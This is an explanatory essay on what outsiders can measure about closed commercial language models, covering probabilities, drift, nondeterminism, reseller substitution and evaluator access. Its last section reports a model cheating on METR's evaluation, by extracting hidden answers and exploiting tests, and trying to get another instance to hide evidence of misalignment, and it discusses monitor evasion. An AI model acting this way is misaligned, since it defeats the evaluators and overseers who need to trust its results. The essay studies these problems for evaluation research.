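| Fine-tuning | Not supported (September 2026) | Not in Anthropic's own API (2025) | Through Google's cloud service (2025) |

The Google column covers the company's cloud service for an older generation of models. Google may have changed these fields since, as the other two companies did. Anthropic's 2025 entries also predate Fable 5.2.

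OpenAI announced the limits on temperature and log-probabilities when it released GPT-6 Astra, and its reference page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Fable 5.2, and its API returns an error if they try to turn reasoning off.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released on 17 November 2026, probably do not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request log-probabilities while reasoning is on, and the GPT-6.2 models reject requests to turn reasoning off. This is an inference, because OpenAI wrote that instruction for earlier GPT-6 models.

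Some of OpenAI's other models, including GPT-6 Luna, let developers switch reasoning off, and the instruction to remove log-probabilities doesn't apply when it is off. But Luna reasons by default, so a researcher who got its probabilities this way would be measuring it in a different mode from the one most developers start with.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers log-probabilities only for the tokens the model writes, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. It has no option for scoring the prompt, so a researcher can't submit "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and get back the total log-probability needed to compare it with another sentence.

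Researchers could try sending "The keys to the cabinet" and looking for "are" among the 20 alternatives the interface returns, but a chat model may start a reply instead of continuing the sentence. The word may also be missing from the list. If the twentieth alternative has a probability of 0.0004, any missing token has at most that probability, but it could be 0.0003 or 0.0000003.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used to allow more. Claude Sonnet 3.7 let developers set both temperature and top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens. Sonnet 4.5 accepted only one of the two, and Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.2 accept neither. OpenAI's change was less orderly. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on its forum, users reported that GPT-5.1 returned some log-probabilities, while other GPT-5 models returned an error that reasoning models didn't support them.

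Anthropic also does not allow prefilling on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The technique uses only text, and some of the most successful output-based methods for finding planted secrets control parts of the conversation in this way (see "Experiments that compare output-only testing with inside access").

### Tests and the access they need

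| Test | Access it needs | Best substitute when only text comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of two sentences | Log-probabilities for text the researcher supplies | Asking which is better, in both orders and with several wordings |
| Comparing surprisal with reading times | The log-probability of every word that people read | Using an open-weight model |
| Calibration | The probability of each possible answer | Asking many times and counting the answers |
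| Contamination check | The training data, or log-probabilities for the test items | Writing new items after the model's training data ends |
| Probing | Activations | A behavioural test of the same ability |
| Causal intervention | Activations that the researcher can change | Changing one thing in the prompt |
| Editing the chain of thought | Raw reasoning, and a way to resume from an edited copy | Planting a hint in the prompt |
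| Tracing an answer to training data | The training data, plus retraining to prove a cause | Searching the public web for possible sources |

The substitutes vary widely in quality. Asking a model to compare two sentences is the weakest in one respect, because its replies can differ from what its probabilities indicate, as Hu and Levy showed.

For studies of reading times, an open-weight model may work as well as a proprietary one. People take longer to read words that the context makes unlikely. Psycholinguists measure how unlikely a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A list of the 20 most likely tokens would leave out many of the high-surprisal words, which slow readers down most. But researchers who want to explain human reading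 rarely need probabilities from a particular company's model, so they can use any open-weight model that predicts text well.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. A tester who sees only text output can ask each question 20 times and treat the share of identical answers as the model's confidence. With 20 samples, the standard error of that share can reach 11 percentage points, so the tester can tell 50% from 90% but not 80% from 85%. Asking the model how confident it is takes only one query, but it measures the model's stated confidence rather than the probability it assigns to the answer.

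Text-only tests can't replace probes or interventions on activations, because a model's replies don't reveal which internal step produced them. Researchers can run those experiments on an open-weight model, but they then need a reason to think the commercial model works the same way.

OpenAI also provides the raw chain of thought for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but withholds it from customers for its newest commercial models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the text is meant for analysis and safety research. It advises developers not to show it to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the developers' private instructions. A researcher can edit this reasoning and see whether the answer changes, but the result would be evidence about gpt-oss and at most suggest a hypothesis about GPT-6.2.

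A web search is a poor replacement for the training data. It may find a page with the exact sentence a model produced, but it can't show that the company trained on that page. It also can't find a source in licensed or private data.

### Estimating a probability from a thousand answers

Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice in reply to the ibuprofen question 1% of the time, and a tester without log-probabilities wants to measure this. The tester asks the question 1,000 times in separate conversations and counts the dangerous replies. The expected count is 10. For a true probability p and n independent answers, the standard error of the estimate is

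√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0031

If 10 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, the estimated rate is 1%, with a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points, or almost a third of the rate itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is narrow enough to rule out a rate of 5% but too wide to show whether an update has halved the rate.

The tester would need about 9,900 answers to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. If the dangerous reply had a probability of one in 10,000, the tester would need about a million answers for the same relative precision.

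Asking a question repeatedly also costs money. GPT-6 Astra's listed price in September 2026 was $50 per million output tokens, including hidden reasoning. A thousand replies would cost $25 at 500 tokens each, or $1,000 at 20,000 tokens each. Most researchers could afford the 1% estimate, but the million-answer version would cost at least $25,000 for a single question.

The count may also be a biased estimate of the network's own probability, because a low temperature or a rule that excludes the least likely tokens can make a rare reply even rarer. The count estimates how often the service gives the reply with its current settings. That frequency is what matters to a patient, but a linguist may want to know the network's own probability.

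For models that reason first, counting has an advantage that is easy to miss. The probability of a reply depends on all the chains of thought r that the model might write:

P(reply | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(reply | prompt, r)

Suppose 99 reasoning chains in 100 lead to safe advice and one leads to dangerous advice, and that the reply is almost fully determined by the end of each chain. Log-probabilities from a typical run would then give the dangerous reply a probability close to zero, because they are conditioned on that run's reasoning. A tester would have to run the model many times to find the 1%. Losing log-probabilities is therefore less serious than it looks for studying how a reasoning model behaves, but much harder to make up for when studying what the model has learned about language.

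### Why full probabilities reveal part of the model

Companies have a commercial reason to limit the probabilities they return. In a transformer's last step, the model multiplies a hidden vector h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, by a fixed table W to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

u = W h

There may be 100,000 logits or more, but all of them are combinations of the numbers in the much shorter list h. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four words and a hidden vector with two numbers, a and b. Its table makes the logits a, b, a + b and a − b. For one prompt they might be 1.2, 0.9, 2.1 and 0.3, and for another 0.5, −1.0, −0.5 and 1.5. Anyone who saw enough of these lists could work out that the first two numbers determine the other two, and so that the hidden vector has length two.

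In a large model too, the lists of logits can't contain more independent directions than the hidden vector has numbers, however many prompts someone tries. Log-probabilities are the logits minus an amount that is the same for every token, which adds at most one direction. A complete set of probabilities therefore reveals the network's width, which many companies keep secret.

Two research groups showed in 2024 that this worked on commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last table of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also recovered the vector size for GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that size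 at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make such extraction harder.

These results reveal less of the model than the word "stealing" may suggest. The outputs don't fully determine W, because for any invertible matrix A, a model with the table WA and the hidden vector A⁻¹h gives the same logits as one with W and h. The outputs also don't show how the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, produce h. Finlayson and colleagues also argue that outsiders could use the information the outputs do reveal to hold companies to account, for instance by checking whether a model has changed.

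OpenAI gave no reason in its changelog for removing log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, so the extraction results may not be the cause. Anthropic says it ties encrypted reasoning to an account to protect private information in shared or leaked transcripts and to hinder distillers, who train their own models on another company's outputs. Both reasons are legitimate, but the restrictions also apply to researchers.

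### Has the model seen the test?

A model may score well on a test because its training data contained the questions and answers, a problem called contamination. Researchers who have the training data can search it for the test items. If they have only log-probabilities, they can still check whether the model assigns a suspiciously higher probability to an item's published wording than to a fresh paraphrase. If the interface returns only text, they have to rely on indirect evidence.

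Researchers have caused some contamination themselves. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 255 papers that had used OpenAI's models. They estimated that in the first year after ChatGPT's release, researchers exposed the models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. This happened through the chat website, where OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on what people typed. From March 2023, it didn't train on API inputs by default. The study counts data that OpenAI could have used, and nobody outside the company knows how much it did use. The models and policies have since changed, but the episode shows why a tester should check the data policy before pasting in a private test.

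The most reliable remedy is to write new questions. OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, so a question written in June shouldn't be in its training data unless it copies an older one. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the model may find the answer online.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can give a rough measure of contamination. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 published questions right but only 78% of 200 new ones. The gap is 12 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions could simply be harder. Giving both sets to people, or to a model released before either set was published, would help show whether the gap comes from contamination or difficulty.

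### What companies disclose about training

Where an interface gives no access to training data, a company could still publish a description of it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. The index covered new companies and changed some indicators between editions, so the drop doesn't measure only a change in how much companies disclose. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, but IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can sell models and still disclose most of the information the index covers.

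The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The first 29 indicators concern data and computing power, and OpenAI received a point for one, because it named its web crawler and explained how website owners can block it. It did not disclose the size of the training data, the mix of languages or the main sources, and it named no outside organisation with direct access to the data.

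A company can disclose something and still score zero. OpenAI had said that it trained the models on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. The scorers judged this too vague to earn the point for methods of acquiring data. OpenAI's statement that it used "rigorous filtering" also earned nothing, because the company didn't explain what the filters removed. An outsider trying to check for contamination would also have found these statements too vague.

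The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't guarantee access. A company could earn points by describing its data in detail and still refuse to let anyone search it.

### What the contract allows

Terms of use can rule out a test that is technically possible. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 barred users from reverse engineering its models, bypassing safety measures, extracting output automatically and using output to develop competing models. Researchers studying what ChatGPT tells the public should ideally send thousands of questions through the website, but the terms forbid using a program to collect the answers. They can use a program with the API, but it may have a different system prompt and different tools from the website.

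Companies also enforce limits automatically, and good-faith research may look much like abuse. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 and 5.1 block attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. Such an attempt might come from someone trying to distil the model or from a researcher studying whether it can accurately report its own reasoning. Companies also restrict some models to approved customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified.

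*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, as long as the researchers followed rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Without it, a researcher who shows that a model will help with a crime risks losing access to the model before finishing the study.

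Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts they suspend. Vetting through universities would leave out some capable independent testers, and an appeal comes only after a suspension has interrupted the work. Either would still be better than leaving the decision entirely to the company whose model is being tested.

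A safe harbour would help most with tests that need only text, such as searching for prompts that defeat a model's safety training. It would not help a researcher who needs the probability of a sentence, because the API does not return it.

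## Measuring a service that changes, varies or is not what it claims

Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 questions to a commercial model in March, repeats the test in June and gets a lower score. The company may have changed the model in between, or the drop may be due to chance. If the researcher bought access from a reseller, the second set of answers may have come from a different model. The researcher can see only the answers, but repeated and well-chosen measurements can do much to separate these explanations.

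### Prime numbers in March and June

Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the best-known test of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same tasks, including identifying prime numbers, to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version of GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly, and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

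But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same four versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. GPT-3.5 shifted in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the answer they tended to give had changed.

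They distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in the first stage of training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. The cheaper training that follows affects how the model responds to a particular prompt, and companies redo it regularly. Behaviour should therefore change a lot between versions while capabilities stay much the same.

Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composite numbers. On the combined test, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March score of 84% looks like real skill, but it may not be. Chen and colleagues drew their composites evenly from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of these are even or end in 5. A model that looked only at the last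 digit, and called every other number prime, would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right:

(100% + 67%) ÷ 2 ≈ 84%

Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, so the same model would have scored zero on their composites.

The matching scores don't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers closely and found that the logic was mostly sound and that seven reached the right conclusion. In another answer, though, GPT-4 wrongly wrote that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder. Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that it tended to list the possible divisors and then say that none worked, without doing any division.

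The results on another task in the revised paper are harder to explain by a habit of saying yes or no. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers there were in short intervals. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from 2,163 characters to 10. Asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June, because the model no longer wrote out the steps.

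So the June version was worse at this task with this prompt. We can't tell from the answers whether a different prompt would have brought the steps back. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a change in behavior and a loss of ability have much the same effect on users whose prompts have stopped working.

### Does a dated version stay the same?

OpenAI had openly labelled the March and June models as different versions. A dated version, or snapshot, has its release date in its name, like the version of GPT-4o dated 2024-08-06. Providers use the date to signal that they will keep serving the same model under that name, which they don't promise for an undated name such as "chat-latest". A researcher who uses dated versions still needs to know whether providers actually keep the model the same.

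Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. Every hour, a program sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, so the program compared the averages of successive 24-hour periods. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring an endpoint this way would cost $0.14 a year.

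The monitoring totaled 42.8 years across all the endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly checks. At the usual 5% significance threshold, those checks would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms if no provider had changed anything. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

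Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This suggests that OpenAI's models were stable in that period, although the high threshold would have hidden small changes. Thirty-four of the 37 were on open-weight models that companies ran for customers. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the changes or tell whether they affected the weights, the software or the hardware.

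This method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely to begin the reply. If the two logits differ by Δ and the temperature is τ, the odds between the tokens are exp(Δ/τ) to 1. If an update moves Δ from 0 to 0.01, the favoured token's share rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which is hard to notice, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001.

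The program finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't let users set the temperature, so outsiders can't run the test on them as designed.

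A service can also change by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who tested the model in those weeks would have recorded the right version name but measured unusual behavior.

### When a version disappears

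A company that keeps a dated version unchanged may still withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions of GPT-3.5 in the drift study are now unavailable, as are the original GPT-3 models. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can replicate research on it, however carefully the original researchers described their methods.

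Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the replies from both months, so anyone can still count how often the June GPT-4 called a number composite. But testing the model on a better set of composites requires a working copy of it. Narayanan and Kapoor could run their 500 composites because the snapshots were still online when the paper appeared.

### Identical requests, different replies

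Replies also vary when nobody has changed anything. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the program draws each token at random. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical replies. In practice they often don't.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a tiny difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

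The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in batches. The software divides the sums differently for large and small batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason for the variation. It rejects the common explanation that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results.

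In its main experiment, the lab sent an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed word can alter everything after it. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

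LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that replies can depend on the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer. Researchers who run their own models can fix the batch size, software and hardware, but customers of a commercial service cannot control any of these.

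### How large a drop is large enough?

Say a model gets 80% of the questions right in March and 75% in June. If each test has n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / n + 0.75 × 0.25 / n)

With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points. The drop is smaller than that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 40% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points and the drop is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time.

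This formula treats the two tests as separate samples of questions. When both use the same questions, counting the answers that changed is more informative. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, five went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way only one time in 16. If instead 15 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the score would also fall by five points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 42% of the time. A researcher who kept only the two total scores couldn't tell these cases apart.

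Running the whole test twice on the same day also helps, because it shows how many answers differ by chance. If 20 answers in 100 differ between two runs in the same afternoon, 25 differences between March and June are little evidence that the service has changed.

GPT-4's score on the prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions. That is a drop of about 17 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. A larger sample of primes wouldn't have helped readers of the first version, because the problem was what the test measured.

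### Which model is answering?

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but the largest are too big for most people to run, so many users buy access from companies that host them. A provider can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by quietly running a smaller one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check for either using only the text the service returns.

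The tester sends the same prompts to the provider's endpoint and to a copy of the model made from Meta's published weights, and collects several answers from each. For any two answers to a prompt, a function k counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, and y and y′ are answers from the endpoint. Suppose that, out of 50 positions, two reference answers agree at 12 on average, two endpoint answers at 16, and one of each at 11. Then D is 12 + 16 − 22, or 6. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 could be luck, the tester can mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new piles and recalculate D, repeating this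 many times.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, it detected the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints from nine providers for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

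Failing this test doesn't prove that a provider cheated. The provider might have quantized the model, made a mistake in the sampling software or trained the model further, and D doesn't show which. Percy Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways a cheating provider could make itself harder to catch. One is to send only some requests to the cheaper model. If the provider diverts a random share s of requests, the expected value of D is s² times its value when all requests are diverted, so diverting one in five reduces it to a 25th. Another is to recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A tester can make this harder by writing new questions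 that look like ordinary use.

Simpler checks did badly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Models asked to identify themselves gave at best their family and developer, and even those answers became unreliable when the system prompt identified the model as Llama.

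The problem also affects proprietary models. Some services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it, without documenting where the answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs and identify 17 of them, used in 187 academic papers. Of 92 projects they found in the code for papers at two major conferences in 2024, 21 had used at least one shadow API.

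Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 endpoints from three of the 17 services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to specially written prompts with those of known models. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but about 37% through the three resellers. A paper that reported the lower figure as Gemini's would have been badly wrong, even if its test questions were sound. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint can support a suspicion of substitution but can't prove it, and they don't extend the failure rate to the other 14 services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time they wrote the paper.

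For the proprietary models, Zhang and colleagues used the developers' own APIs as the reference. This can reveal that a reseller's service differs from the developer's, but it can't check the developer. Anyone can download Llama's weights to use as a reference, but no outsider has the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. For those models, a tester can at most show that today's answers resemble last month's, or that a reseller's answers resemble the company's. If OpenAI or Anthropic served a quantized version from the first day, outsiders would have no original to compare it with.

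Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments as a possible solution. This hardware can certify which program it is running, so a customer could verify the model without seeing its weights. It would work for closed models too, but only if providers adopted it.

### What to write down

Michaelov and colleagues advise anyone who uses a closed model to report the date of the test and the model version, as precisely as possible. They say that even an approximate version helps readers see when they should not assume the model still behaves as reported. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to disclose which service supplied the answers and to verify it where they can.

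| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| The full version name, and who sold the access | Ruling out a reseller, or a name that has since moved to another model |
| The date and time of every run | Matching the result against known updates and faults |
| Complete prompts and settings, including any system prompt and tools | Repeating the test on the same version or a newer one |
| The number of runs per question, and how much they differed | Judging whether a difference could be chance |
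| Every answer in full, question by question | Rescoring the test after the model is gone |
| For open weights, the source, software and hardware, and if possible a stored copy | Running the same model again |

These records describe what the researcher did, but outsiders cannot record some parts of a closed service, such as hidden system prompts and the routing of requests between models. Only the case in the last row of the table allows a real replication.

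### Should closed models be baselines?

In language model research, a baseline is the system that researchers compare their own method with. By 2023, GPT-4 was the obvious choice because it was the best model available. Willison's *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* quotes a post in which the linguist Anna Rogers objected to this choice. She argued that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" and proposed a rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

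The rule is milder than the argument for it. Researchers may still test GPT-4, but reviewers may not reject a paper for leaving it out. According to Michaelov and colleagues, ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the field's main conferences, now gives its reviewers similar guidance. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) state their position in their title, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, ask psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their use.

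Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and Gemini, and somebody has to study what these services tell them. A test of Llama can't establish whether ChatGPT gives safe advice about medicines. Michaelov and colleagues accept part of this case for testing closed models. They say researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products if companies offered fixed versions and kept them available, although researchers still couldn't say why one did better than another. They also accept using closed models as they are now to prove, with a single output, that something is possible, or to propose solutions that people then check by other means, such as a mathematical proof.

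Rogers's stronger claim goes too far. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, and Narayanan and Kapoor showed what was wrong with the first interpretation of this by testing the model on more numbers. Their study of a closed model was meaningful, and it was useful to people who relied on the service at the time. But GPT-4 would have been a poor baseline for a new primality test. A comparison made in March would have given a very different result from one made in June, and nobody could now repeat either.

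An open-weight model is a better baseline only if the researchers know what they ran. Nearly all the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues recorded in 2025, and all the mismatches that Gao and colleagues found, were on open-weight models hosted by third parties. Researchers who name Llama 3 as their baseline but buy the answers from a provider without testing the endpoint have much the same problem as those who use GPT-4.

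## What outside evaluators have been given, and what they could conclude

A few organisations get more access from AI companies than paying customers do. They may test a model before its release, read its raw chain of thought, or send staff to work in the company's offices. Their reports partly show what they can establish with this access, although the companies they assess usually have a say in what the reports contain.

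### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
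|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs before release, raw chain of thought, a version without refusal training, safety filters that can be turned off | System prompt, safety measures, general topics in the training data | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Methods of the company's internal tests, deployment settings | Large jumps in ability |
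| AL3 | Activations, gradients, training with any objective the evaluator chooses | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues class AL1 as black-box access, but it includes raw reasoning and control over the safety filters, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer ordinary customers of their newest models. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without much risk to security. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

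They are less clear about time. They list at least 20 business days for AL1, but also write that AL1 evaluators have too little time to rerun tests or design their own. Evaluators have often had much less than 20 days. For example, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The scheme doesn't cover what evaluators may publish, although this matters a great deal. It also concerns tests of a model, so it applies only loosely when outsiders examine a company's monitoring or training.

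### A model that cheated on its test

The nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with roughly AL1 access. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software and answered a questionnaire about its key claims.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR counted the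 attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR counted a detected cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Thirteen hours is less than two days' work. At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years.

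Counting a cheat as a failure probably underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Deeper access to the model probably wouldn't have fixed this, because evaluators who could see its activations would still have to decide how to score a cheat. Tasks that the model couldn't exploit would help more. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

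METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They may well be right, but they depend more on OpenAI's figures and on extrapolation than on METR's own measurement.

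METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported misbehaviour by the model during internal use, including attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasons that a company that catches and reports such overt misbehaviour would probably catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

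The first part of this argument is rather weak, since monitors that catch clumsy attempts may miss careful ones. The second part means a clean record wouldn't be very reassuring either. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are getting better at evading the monitors, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. According to METR, the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

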